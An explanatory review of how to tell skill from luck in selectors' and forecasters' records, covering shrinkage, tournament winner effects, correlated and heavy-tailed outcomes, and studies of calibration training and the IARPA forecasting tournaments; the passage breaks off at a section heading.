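| 1% | 2% | 979 | 196 |

Skill is hard to prove when successes are rare, as the last row shows. A selector who doubles the success rate from 1% to 2% is very valuable, but nobody could prove it from the hits of one career. NIST also recommends a correction that adds 10 picks to the second row and 100 to the last. All these figures assume the field average is known exactly and the selector chooses from the same kind of applicants as everyone else. They also leave out the years between a grant and its results.

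### What a short record is worth

Most decisions about selectors have to rely on much shorter records. Suppose 8 of a grant maker's 20 grants succeeded, in a field where the average success rate is 20%. The observed rate is 40%, but the expected rate for the next 20 grants is lower.

The size of the correction depends on how much grant makers' true hit rates differ. If those rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the variance due to skill is 5² = 25 squared percentage points. The variance due to luck in 20 picks is 20 × 80 ÷ 20 = 80. If everyone made 20 picks, skill would therefore account for 25 ÷ (25 + 80), or 24%, of the variance in their records.

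Shrinkage multiplies the gap between a record and the average by this share. The grant maker's hit rate is 20 points above average, and 24% of 20 is about 5, so the best estimate of the true hit rate is about 5 points above average, or 25%. After 20 picks, that estimate is still uncertain by nearly 5 points either way, which is hardly less than before the first pick.

The longer the record, the closer the estimate should be to the observed hit rate. If the grant maker kept up the 40% rate for 64 picks, skill and luck would contribute equally to the variance and the estimate would be 30%. After 200 picks, it would be 35%. If true hit rates varied by 10 points rather than 5, the original 20 picks would be enough to support an estimate of about 31%.

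An analyst therefore has to estimate how much selectors differ, which requires records from many of them. With 20 picks from each selector, the analyst can calculate the variance of their hit rates and subtract the 80 expected from luck. If the observed variance is 105, the estimated variance from skill is 25, which means true hit rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Even with fifty selectors, though, the observed variance could easily be 20 higher or lower by chance, so the same method might put that standard deviation at about 2 points or nearly 7.

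Shrinkage works when the group is sensible. Statisticians used 18 baseball players' batting averages from their first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Moving each early average towards the group average cut the squared error by more than half. For a grant maker, a sensible group would be other grant makers who choose from similar applicants.

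The share of variance due to skill also limits how well anyone could predict results. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) defines the role of skill in a field as how much knowing people's skill reduces the variance of outcomes. If that reduction is 24%, even knowing every selector's skill perfectly would explain only 24% of the variance in their records. The share would be higher with 200 picks each, so the balance between skill and luck depends on the length of the records as well as the field.

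### Why the best of many records is inflated

An average selector with a true hit rate of 20% has about a 3% chance of getting at least 8 hits in 20 picks. That makes 8 hits fairly impressive if someone chose this selector for study before seeing the results. But if a foundation looks through the records of 100 average selectors, there is a 96% chance that at least one has 8 or more hits, and a 63% chance that at least one has 9 or more. If the foundation hires the selector with the best record, it could be hiring someone with no special skill.

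The shrunken estimate of 25% needs no further correction for the number of records searched, provided the assumed spread of skill is right, because it already takes into account how rare very good selectors are. The 3% figure does need that correction, because a p-value for the best record in a large group means little without it.

Forecasting tournaments have the same problem, and Aldous found that it can be severe. In the main simulation, 300 contestants answered 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. Their typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The most accurate contestants never won, and the winner was most likely to be ranked around 100th in true accuracy.

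The best contestants in a forecasting tournament all make almost the same forecasts, so they all get almost the same score. Less accurate contestants do worse on average, but their errors differ, and some are lucky enough that most of their errors lean towards what happened. If all the true probabilities are 50%, a perfect forecaster's squared errors over 100 questions add up to exactly 25. Someone who randomly says 40% or 60% on each question gets a total of 26 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. For someone who says 30% or 70%, the average is 29 and the standard deviation about 2. Among 300 contestants, Aldous expects the winner's total to be about 23, lower than the perfect forecaster's 25.

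The result depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous gave even the best contestants a typical error of 10 or 15 points, more accurate contestants became more likely to win, although many winners still came from outside the very top. The simulation also assumed that contestants make independent errors. People who read the same news often err in the same direction, and if their forecasts differ less, a lucky win may be less likely. Some forecasters in real tournaments have also stayed accurate in later years, which is better evidence of skill than a single win.

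Prizes for first place can make matters worse. MacKay explains that someone in second or third place near the end of a contest has a reason to exaggerate, because an honest forecast may offer little chance of overtaking the leader. MacKay led the 2010 contest with a few games to go and gave unusually cautious forecasts to protect the lead. The department later switched to a score with no limit on the penalty for false certainty, but some players still took that risk and finished with a score of minus infinity.

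### Outcomes that share their luck

The calculations so far treat outcomes as independent. But if a grant maker funds twenty people in one field and the field becomes fashionable, many of them will succeed. If the average correlation between outcomes is *r*, then *n* outcomes contain about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, twenty grants count as about seven, and no number of grants in that field would count as more than ten.

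Forecasters face the same problem when many questions depend on one event. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions, and sought variety partly because correlation between questions weakens a test. Even so, 121 were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza. An AI model that compared pairs of questions on the same topic rated 70% of the pairs completely different, but a single ceasefire could settle many questions that look different. If the luck in a forecaster's scores on those 121 questions had an average correlation of 0.1, they would count as about nine independent questions.

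Outcomes can also affect one another directly. An early success helps an investor attract better companies, which makes later successes easier. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) shows that when this happens, a failure followed by a success can be better evidence of ability than two successes.

In one version of the model, half the people are able and half are not. At the first attempt, able people succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%. After a success, the rates rise to 70% and 59.5%, so a second success is only weak evidence of ability. After a failure, able people still succeed 50% of the time, but the others succeed only 5% of the time. Someone who fails and then succeeds therefore has an 87% chance of being able, compared with 64% for someone who succeeds twice.

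A failure followed by a success can be better evidence of ability than two successes, but this depends on how much an early failure lowers less able people's chances of succeeding later. If they still succeeded 30% of the time after failing, a person who recovered would have only a 53% chance of being able, and two successes would be better evidence. Denrell and colleagues found some support for the idea in an experiment on music downloads, where songs that started out unpopular were of higher quality than initially popular songs that ended with the same market share.

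### When a few huge successes dominate

Hit rates count all successes equally, but many selectors care how large a success is. Most of the value may come from very few people or projects. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, report that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two-thirds of the total market value. *The Best and the Rest* (2012) studied 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and argued that individual performance often doesn't follow a bell curve, because there are far more extreme performers than a bell curve predicts.

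The Y Combinator figures imply that companies in the top 0.5% are worth, on average, more than 130 times as much as the average company. Someone who picked 20 Y Combinator companies at random would have about a 10% chance of including one from the top group. An investor whose every pick was twice as likely to be a top company would still have an 82% chance of finding none. Most of the skilled investors would therefore look worse than the few random pickers who found one.

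Averages from such records settle very slowly. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) calculates how many observations it takes to get an average as stable as one from 30 observations on a bell curve. For one moderately heavy-tailed distribution, a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3, it takes 543. For the distribution behind the 80/20 rule, in which 20% of people have 80% of the total, it takes more than a billion, so a selector could not tell skill from luck there just by keeping a longer record of total value.

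Extreme luck also changes what an extreme success shows about a person's skill. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) uses a model in which half the people have a skill of 1 and half a skill of 0, and each person's result is their skill plus luck. The table shows the chance that a person whose result exceeds a given level is skilled. The calculation for long-tailed luck uses a *t*-distribution with one degree of freedom, in which enormous values are fairly common.

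| Result above | Skilled, if luck follows a bell curve | Skilled, if luck is long-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 53% |

In this example, skill adds 1 to a person's result and luck supplies the rest. Higher results are always better evidence of skill when luck follows a bell curve, but when luck has long tails, a result above 10 barely helps tell a skilled person from an unskilled one. The skilled person needs luck above 9 to get that result and the unskilled person needs luck above 10, and the two are almost equally rare.

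In 2012 Denrell and Liu argued that the most extreme performers may not be the most able. As *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* summarises their explanation, success can lead to more success, which magnifies small accidents. An extraordinary result therefore suggests that the person was in a situation where the effects of luck accumulate. A more moderate success can be better evidence of ability because it is more likely to come from a situation where luck matters less. The same caution applies to disasters, which may start with a small mistake and grow through events that nobody could control.

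*Talent vs Luck* (2018) reports a related result from 100 runs of a computer simulation. The most successful person was usually somewhat more talented than average, but people with talent above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 came first in only 3% of runs. Such people were also rare in the simulation, so they could have come first this seldom even if each of them had a better chance than anyone less talented.

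Repeated success can still be evidence of skill if the luck is new each time. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens simulated 50 firms and replaced the worst-performing 10% in every period. When each firm kept the same luck throughout its life, drawn from a long-tailed distribution, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. When luck changed independently every period, the proportion of skilled firms kept rising. Several good results in unrelated fields may therefore be better evidence of a grant maker's skill than a single spectacular result, or several results that all followed from one success.

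### Getting more from each outcome

Recording how well each person did, rather than only whether they succeeded, can make a record more informative. Suppose the results in a field follow a bell curve and "success" means reaching the top 20%. A selector with a 30% hit rate would be choosing people who do about 0.32 standard deviations better than average. Detecting that difference takes about 78 picks if each result is graded, compared with 137 if only hits and misses are recorded. When results are very unequal, ranking them or taking logarithms helps keep one huge success from dominating the rest. But an investor who earns most of the money from such successes may not want to reduce their weight.

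Forecasters can give graded answers too. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024), participants answered 15 questions by giving several points of a probability distribution instead of the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The score for an inflation forecast, for instance, can then reflect how far the forecast was from the actual figure.

It also helps to have everyone answer the same questions. In Aldous's model, two perfect forecasters with the same 100 questions would always tie. If each answered a different set of 100, with the same mix of true probabilities, luck alone would typically separate their average scores by about 0.026, more than twice the effect of a ten-point error. When forecasters answer different questions, researchers can adjust the scores for difficulty, as *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) did for 398 questions. Two grant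 makers who rate the same applicants are also easier to compare, but only if results arrive for the applicants they disagreed about.

Pooling the records of several judges gives faster answers about a group or a method, but doesn't show which judge is best. Ten grant makers who each make five grants a year reach 137 picks in under three years, enough to tell whether together they beat a known field average of 20% by 10 points. Comparing two methods takes longer because both hit rates are uncertain. If half the group used interviews and the other half work samples, telling a 20% success rate from a 30% one would take about 290 picks for each method, or nearly twelve years.

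Anyone who keeps checking a growing record also needs to allow for the number of checks. If an employer runs a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. Choe and Ramdas (2023) developed a method for comparing two forecasters that stays valid however often someone looks at the results, and tried it on baseball and weather forecasts. But its margins of error are wider than those of a single test at a fixed date.

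## Experiments that train calibration

Forecasters may have to wait months for enough events to resolve before they can check their calibration. Psychologists avoid the wait by asking questions whose answers they already know, such as which of two cities has more people. The participant picks an answer and states the chance that it is right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. A participant can answer 200 of these questions in one session and soon afterwards see how their probabilities compared with the answers.

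### One round of feedback does most of the work

In the first experiment of *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people made 200 judgements in each of 11 sessions and received feedback on their performance after each session. As Stone and Opel describe it, each person saw a graph of their stated probabilities against the share of right answers, along with their Brier score and figures for calibration and overconfidence. An experimenter then discussed the results with them for five to ten minutes. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern.

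One summary of 200 answers can be enough to show people how to correct their confidence, and more summaries showing the same error would not help much. Suppose someone says 90% on 50 of the questions and gets 75% of those right. Chance would typically move that share by about six percentage points, so a gap of 15 points is fairly clear. In the next session, the person can say 75% or 80% when they would have said 90%.

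The two experiments trained only 24 people, and about a third of the participants already seemed to use probabilities quite well on some tasks. The training transferred modestly to several related tasks but not at all to two others.

Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, used real forecasts instead of general-knowledge questions. Participants forecast 55 college football games in each of four weekly sessions. Some received only the results, while others received feedback about their calibration or their discrimination, or a summary based on another way of splitting the Brier score. Feedback about calibration improved calibration, mainly by reducing overconfidence, but did not affect discrimination. The improvement came all at once rather than gradually. People who received feedback about their discrimination did not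 improve on any measure.

The group that received only results became less overconfident over the four weeks, but its Brier scores and calibration got worse. Niu and Harvey (2022) point out in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* that every group in this experiment received some feedback, so the changes in the results-only group may have had other causes.

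### Calibration and knowledge need different lessons

Stone and Opel did have a control group, 25 students who did an unrelated task. Another 30 heard the art history lecture, and 29 received performance feedback. An experimenter showed each student in the feedback group a graph of their first 100 judgements, explained it for two to five minutes and advised them to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate. The table shows the results before and after. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of right answers, so a negative number means underconfidence.

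| | Performance feedback | Lecture | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Discrimination, hard slides | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Discrimination, easy slides | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

On the hard slides, performance feedback reduced overconfidence by about six points more than the unrelated task did. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the smaller difference on the easy slides was not significant. Discrimination improved no more than in the control group.

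The students who had received performance feedback became less overconfident by avoiding extreme answers. They rarely said 0% or 100% and gave most of their answers between 30% and 70%, while 0% and 100% were the most common answers in the other two groups. A student could move answers toward the middle without learning anything about art. The students kept their graphs and notes during the second test, so the experiment doesn't show how long they would have remembered the advice.

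The lecture taught students to tell the periods apart but made them more overconfident, especially on the easy slides. Stone and Opel suggest that it presented the features of each period as firm rules, so students thought they had learned more than they had. They also cite a 1965 study by Oskamp in which clinical psychologists and students answered questions about a man as they read more and more about him. The participants' accuracy hardly improved, but their confidence kept rising. A grant maker who reads a longer file on each applicant could become overconfident in the same way.

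### Can outcomes alone improve calibration?

Niu and Harvey tested whether people could become better calibrated just by seeing the right answers. In their first experiment, participants saw ten years of inflation figures for an unnamed country, forecast the figure for 2019, and stated the chance that their forecast was within 20% of the true value. Each participant did this for 20 countries. One group saw the true figure after each of the first ten forecasts, but not after the last ten. The other group received no feedback.

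| Averages for 87 participants | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimate of inflation (points) | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Size of error, ignoring direction (points) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Confidence, first ten countries | 49% | 56% |
| Confidence, last ten countries | 47% | 60% |
| Overconfidence, last ten countries (points) | 24 | 38 |

Both groups overestimated inflation, but the group that had received feedback did so by less. That group was also less overconfident, partly because the other group became more confident over time. The differences remained after feedback stopped, so Niu and Harvey conclude that people had learned something rather than just tried harder while receiving feedback.

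The forecasts were no more accurate overall, though, because feedback also made them more erratic. Niu and Harvey think people saw how much the true figures varied and tried to imitate this in their forecasts. Averaging many people's forecasts removes much of the erratic error but none of the error that everyone shares. A survey of hundreds of people could therefore become more accurate even if its average respondent did not.

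Calibration also remained poor. In both groups, only about a quarter of forecasts were within 20% of the true figure, yet people who received feedback still gave themselves almost a 50% chance of being that close. Their Brier score was about 0.29, compared with 0.35 in the other group (lower is better). Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and saying 25% every time about 0.19.

Another limitation is that every outcome came from 2019, when inflation fell in 14 of the 20 countries. People may have learned that inflation was low that year, rather than that they tend to overestimate it. Niu and Harvey doubt this because forecasts did not gradually fall during the first ten countries. But there would have been no gradual fall if people learned it from the first one or two results. An experiment with outcomes from several years could separate the two explanations. If people had only learned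 to expect low inflation, training would make their forecasts worse in a year when prices rose quickly.

A second experiment, with 388 people in the analysis, varied how often feedback came and whether it described one forecast or an average of several. Feedback reduced overconfidence by only about four percentage points this time, and two rounds of it worked as well as ten. Summaries were no better than single results at reducing the overestimation of inflation, and people who received them were about five points more overconfident. This seems to contradict the argument of Goodwin and colleagues that summaries help people ignore noise. But these summaries covered at most five forecasts and reported only the average error in the inflation figures. They left out how often the forecasts had been within 20%, which people needed to know to correct their confidence.

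Earlier experiments on outcome feedback had conflicting results. Niu and Harvey reviewed them and conclude that feedback can correct people's confidence when the questions are alike, but usually not when they are unrelated. In a 1993 experiment by Winman and Juslin, people judged which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden. Those who learned whether each answer was right lost their overconfidence by the fourth block of questions, while a control group stayed overconfident. Subbotin found in 1996 that feedback made people less underconfident about easy comparisons of European cities or countries, but it did not reduce overconfidence about hard ones and had no effect on unrelated questions. Similarity plausibly helps because people can use the answer to one question to judge how hard the next will be.

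A much larger test, reported in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025), found that neither of two kinds of feedback improved calibration, even with similar questions. In two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, participants judged which of two cities had the larger population. One group learned whether each choice was right and saw its percentage of right answers after each block. A second group also received a score for every answer and a report of its overconfidence or underconfidence after each block. A control group received no training.

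The score came from a rule that *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) had introduced for training. The rule modifies the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily, to make the numbers easier for users to understand. The 2018 paper argues that ease of use can sometimes matter more than strict properness, which gives forecasters a reason to state what they really believe. In the experiments, however, the score did not help people become better calibrated.

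Perhaps people ignored the numbers on the screen. Martin and Mandel note that the methods that have worked usually involve intensive sessions with an experienced trainer. Stone and Opel's students had to repeat the advice back to the experimenter, and those who got it wrong received more training. Sieck and Arkes found that a chart of confidence and accuracy did nothing until students had to recall the numbers and work out a correction. The benefit may come from having to decide what to change, which many automated programs do not require.

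### Learning to say lower numbers

Successful training may mostly teach people to lower their confidence, whether or not it was too high. Kelly and Mandel found evidence of this in a study of 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took a commercial course from Hubbard Decision Research.

The course takes three to four hours and includes six calibration tests with feedback. In one exercise, called the equivalent bet, a trainee who is 80% sure of an answer imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if the answer is right and spinning a wheel with an 80% chance of winning $1,000. A trainee who prefers the wheel should lower their confidence, and one who prefers to bet on the answer should raise it, until the two bets seem equally good. In another exercise, trainees assume that their answer is wrong and explain why.

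Before and after the course, the analysts answered two kinds of question about city populations. In one, they gave a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true number. They were overconfident on these questions, as their ranges contained the true number only about 56% of the time, averaged over the two tests. In the other, they judged which of two cities was larger and stated their confidence. They were underconfident on these, with stated confidence averaging 12 points below their accuracy.

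After the course, their ranges were much better calibrated, but they had become more underconfident about the pairs of cities. The course would have looked very effective if the researchers had tested only the ranges. Average overconfidence across the two tasks fell from 21 points to 1, but that is misleading too, because ranges that were still too narrow offset the increased underconfidence about the cities.

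Kelly and Mandel think the course itself may encourage underconfidence. It tells trainees that most people are overconfident and advises them to start with extremely wide ranges. Explaining why an answer is wrong also gives even well-calibrated trainees reasons to doubt it. This could be a problem for intelligence agencies, because Mandel and Barnes found underconfidence in an earlier analysis of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts. Such analysts might need training that raises their confidence.

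A follow-up to the 1980 training experiments had already suggested the same problem. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 500 questions to people they had trained three to twelve months earlier, to untrained people, and to eight experts on probability judgement, including themselves.

| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
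| Number of people | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| Right answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Of these, right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The experts knew that people tend to be overconfident and corrected for it so strongly that all eight were underconfident. They were hardly better calibrated than the untrained group. The trained group did best, which suggests that the effects of training can last for months. But the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and they asked only the trained people and the experts to be as well calibrated as possible.

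The last row of the table compares how much people's confidence rose from hard to easy questions with how much their accuracy rose. The ideal value is 1. In the trained group, confidence rose by only about three points for every ten-point rise in accuracy, no better than in the untrained group. People therefore tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Training lowered people's confidence overall but did not teach them to recognise which questions were hard. Four decades later, Niu and Harvey similarly found that feedback reduced overconfidence by about the same amount for countries that were easy to forecast and countries that were hard to forecast.

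Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore warned that the trained group might have been lucky in the difficulty of the test. They estimated that trained people would be best calibrated on a test where they got 63% right, and untrained people on one where they got 78% right. The trained group got 67% right, which was close to its ideal and to the difficulty of the questions it had practised on. An easier test could have made the untrained group look better.

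Differences in starting confidence and question difficulty may explain many of the conflicting results about feedback. Stone and Opel describe a 1987 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, who gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who saw the answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others were overconfident. In a 1997 study by Stankov and Crawford, however, feedback on a vocabulary test increased overconfidence, perhaps because people thought they were doing better than they were.

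It might also explain why Martin and Mandel found no effect. Kelly and Mandel's analysts were underconfident when they compared pairs of cities, and if the participants in the larger experiments weren't very overconfident at the start either, feedback had little overconfidence to correct. A better test would include both hard and easy questions. People who had learned to judge their own knowledge would lower their confidence on the hard ones and raise it on the easy ones.

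### From trivia to forecasts

Calibration courses often promise to improve judgement beyond quiz questions. *Does “calibrated probability assessment” training work?*, a forum post, summarises Douglas Hubbard's claims in the book *How to Measure Anything*. Trainees practise on questions such as the air distance from Los Angeles to New York. According to Hubbard's data, this helps them estimate other things, including the chances of future events. In one example, chief technology officers made more accurate predictions about new technology after the training. Hubbard's company sells the training, so the claims need independent testing. Kelly and Mandel's independent study tested the analysts on city populations, not on forecasts.

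A trivia test can quickly show whether someone's 90% answers are right about 90% of the time on that kind of question, and whether they say 100% far too often. But a good result doesn't show that the person knows anything useful. A trainee asked for twenty 90% ranges could appear perfectly calibrated by giving eighteen that are absurdly wide and two that are absurdly narrow.

Trivia tests may also exaggerate how overconfident people are. As Niu and Harvey explain, later researchers found that early experiments had included too many questions with surprising answers. When they picked questions at random from a whole category, overconfidence fell greatly. In a 1982 study by Wright, people were less overconfident about future events than about equally difficult questions on past ones. Someone who learns from a tricky quiz to lower their confidence by 15 points on every answer may therefore lower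 it too much when forecasting.

*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) tested more directly whether general training improves forecasts. Over 11 weeks, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football. The more challenging version of the training took less than 30 minutes and needed no expert trainer. It modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. The training was not specific to football, so the result is some evidence of transfer.

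Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because the effect was small and they don't know how the app produced it. They compared students with similar ones, which can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. Also, if the students all forecast the same 52 games, an unusual number of surprise results would have favoured whichever group had learned to state lower probabilities. Tournaments that last several years give a better test, and Chang and colleagues used them to evaluate a course that took less than an hour.

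### Should people train for calibration at all?

Two years after the first training experiments, one of the researchers who had run them questioned whether such training made sense. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), a probability describes what a person believes, and the laws of probability require only that the person's beliefs be consistent with each other. Kadane and Lichtenstein showed that someone with consistent beliefs always expects to be well calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next judgement. Without that feedback, they expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent.

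Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 70% chance of winning each of 100 seats because there is a 70% chance of a national swing that would win them all. The party will win either every seat or none, so the forecaster knows that the share of seats it wins won't be 70%. This doesn't make the forecasts unreasonable. If the results came in one at a time, the forecaster could change the remaining forecasts after the first result and would be well calibrated from then on.

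A participant's errors on quiz questions can be correlated in the same way, because participants usually don't know whether the experimenter has chosen straightforward questions or tricky ones. If the questions are tricky, a participant with consistent beliefs could look badly overconfident. Kadane and Lichtenstein saw limited practical value in calibration studies and concluded that training people to be calibrated might be misplaced, though they didn't think this problem invalidated the many findings of overconfidence.

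In *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, Kadane and Fischhoff (2013) gave a related argument against correcting probabilities with a fixed rule. Suppose an overconfident forecaster decides to say 70% whenever they would have said 80%. The chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%, so the forecaster must also change every 20% to 30%. But if five candidates in an election each have a 20% chance of winning, the rule gives each of them 30%, for a total of 150%.

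If exactly one of *n* equally likely outcomes will happen, each has a probability of 1/*n*. A fixed rule must give them all the same new probability, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1, so each stays at 1/*n*. An event that covers *k* of those outcomes must then stay at *k*/*n*. This holds for any *n*, so the only fixed rule that never causes a contradiction is to change nothing. Corrections that depend on the kind of event are still possible. For example, a weather forecaster who predicts rain too often can lower the probabilities they give for rain and raise those for dry weather.

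The argument assumes that the original probabilities were consistent, but people's often are not. Kadane and Fischhoff note that people's estimates of how many quiz questions they answered correctly often differ from the number their probabilities imply. Someone whose confidence averages 80% over 50 questions should expect 40 right answers. If they say 35, at least one judgement must be wrong, and feedback could help them find a better number for how sure they feel.

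The reply is therefore compatible with training but not with a universal correction. People's stated confidence also depends on details such as the scale they use and how hard they expect the questions to be, so a correction that improves calibration in one test could worsen it in another. Kadane and Fischhoff recommend prompt and clear feedback, a reason to be honest about uncertainty, and checks that a person's probabilities are consistent. A forecaster with many short-term questions can get such feedback regularly, but a grant maker may have to judge twenty people before seeing any results.

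## Training and practice in forecasting tournaments

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the research office of the US intelligence agencies, sponsored four forecasting tournaments, each lasting about nine months. Five university-based teams competed in the first two to give the most accurate daily probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test or a downgrade of Greek debt. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different ways of working, so the tournaments also served as experiments in improving forecasts. After two years it was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams.

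Forecasters received 100 to 150 questions a year. They chose which to answer and could change a forecast until the question closed. The project averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open after their first forecast. It updated the scores whenever a question closed and showed them to participants, with rankings. Because every group received this feedback, the tournaments can show the effect of adding a course to it, but not the effect of the feedback itself.

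These tournaments used the doubled Brier scale, on which a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. According to *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, someone who gave every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.53 in the first two years. The 743 regular participants in that analysis averaged 0.30.

### A course of less than an hour

Chang and colleagues tested an online course that took less than an hour. It taught people to start from a comparison class, a group of similar past events whose base rate they could look up. It also covered averaging several estimates, using statistical models and avoiding common biases. In year 1, another group took a course on scenarios, which taught them to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. From year 3, the main course included some political science.

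| Year | Control group | Trained group | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability course | 0.42 (152 people) | 0.38 (119 people) | 10% |
| 1, scenario course | 0.42 (the same 152) | 0.38 (113 people) | 11% |
| 2 | 0.39 (194 people) | 0.34 (205 people) | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 (116 people) | 0.32 (97 people) | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 (131 people) | 0.35 (102 people) | 7% |

Trained forecasters did significantly better than untrained ones in every year. (The paper's text swaps the two groups' figures for year 4, which would mean training made people worse, but its table matches the 7% gain.) The two groups' scores overlapped a lot. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen trained forecaster would have beaten a randomly chosen untrained one about 66% of the time in year 2 and 58% in year 4.

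Chang and colleagues analysed only people who had answered more than 30 questions in a year. Trained people answered fewer questions in year 1, so those who reached the threshold may have been unusually committed, which could make the groups less comparable. But Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, also found that training helped in a much larger sample of about 1,600 people from the same year.

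Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and discrimination, whereas performance feedback had improved only calibration in Stone and Opel's experiment. The improvement in discrimination may have come from the part of the training that taught people how to find information about the events, such as how often similar ones had happened.

In year 4, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of the course's ten principles they had used. Forecasts marked as using comparison classes had a better average score (0.17) than forecasts with no box ticked (0.37). Comparison classes may have improved these forecasts, or people may have used them mostly on easier questions with obvious precedents. Forecasts marked as using a post-mortem, a review of what went wrong, averaged 1.04, presumably because people review their forecasts after mistakes. The political science principles,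 taken together, were not associated with better scores.

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that the benefits lasted for the whole forecasting year, with no sign of fading. However, forecasters could reread the material whenever they liked, and the effect might not have lasted as long if they couldn't.

### A year of experience brought no clear gain

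Chang and colleagues found that forecasters who had taken part before had no significant advantage over newcomers. They should have had one if regular scores and practice made people better. People quote this result much less often than the benefits of the course.

| | Newcomers | Veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2, untrained | 0.39 (46 people) | 0.39 (148 people) |
| Year 2, trained | 0.35 (52 people) | 0.34 (153 people) |
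| Year 3, untrained | 0.33 (60 people) | 0.36 (56 people) |
| Year 3, trained | 0.32 (44 people) | 0.33 (53 people) |

The group sizes imply that only 26 of the 233 forecasters in year 4 were veterans, and the paper gives no separate scores for them.

These comparisons could have missed a small gain. On a scale adjusted for question difficulty, the untrained veterans of year 2 did 0.02 worse than the newcomers, with a margin of error of about 0.09. A true improvement of 0.07, about half the effect of training that year, would fit those figures.

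The researchers also couldn't assign experience at random. People chose whether to return for a second year, and those who did may have differed from newcomers in other ways. Some of the newcomers in year 3 weren't beginners, because they had already forecast for the rival teams that lost their funding. The project had moved its most accurate forecasters into separate teams after year 1, and if the analysis left them out, it would slightly understate the veterans' accuracy. A better test would have a random half of the applicants wait a year while the other half forecast, then give both halves the same questions.

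Calibration showed the same pattern as overall accuracy. Moore and colleagues found no significant differences in calibration among people in their first, second and third years of forecasting.

*The psychology of intelligence analysis* reports that, in the first two years, people who did well on a test of abstract reasoning made more accurate forecasts, but the correlation fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. This could be a sign of learning, as practice may have helped other people catch up. But the correlation would also fall if luck played a larger part in the later questions, and a smaller gap doesn't show that anyone improved.

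Forecasters could also learn the wrong lesson from a single outcome. In September 2011, they estimated the chance of a deadly clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their forecasts as the deadline approached. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coastguard officer. Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Those scores correspond to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%. Lowering a forecast as time runs out is usually right, but someone who learned only from this result might stop doing it.

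### Does updating more often count as practice?

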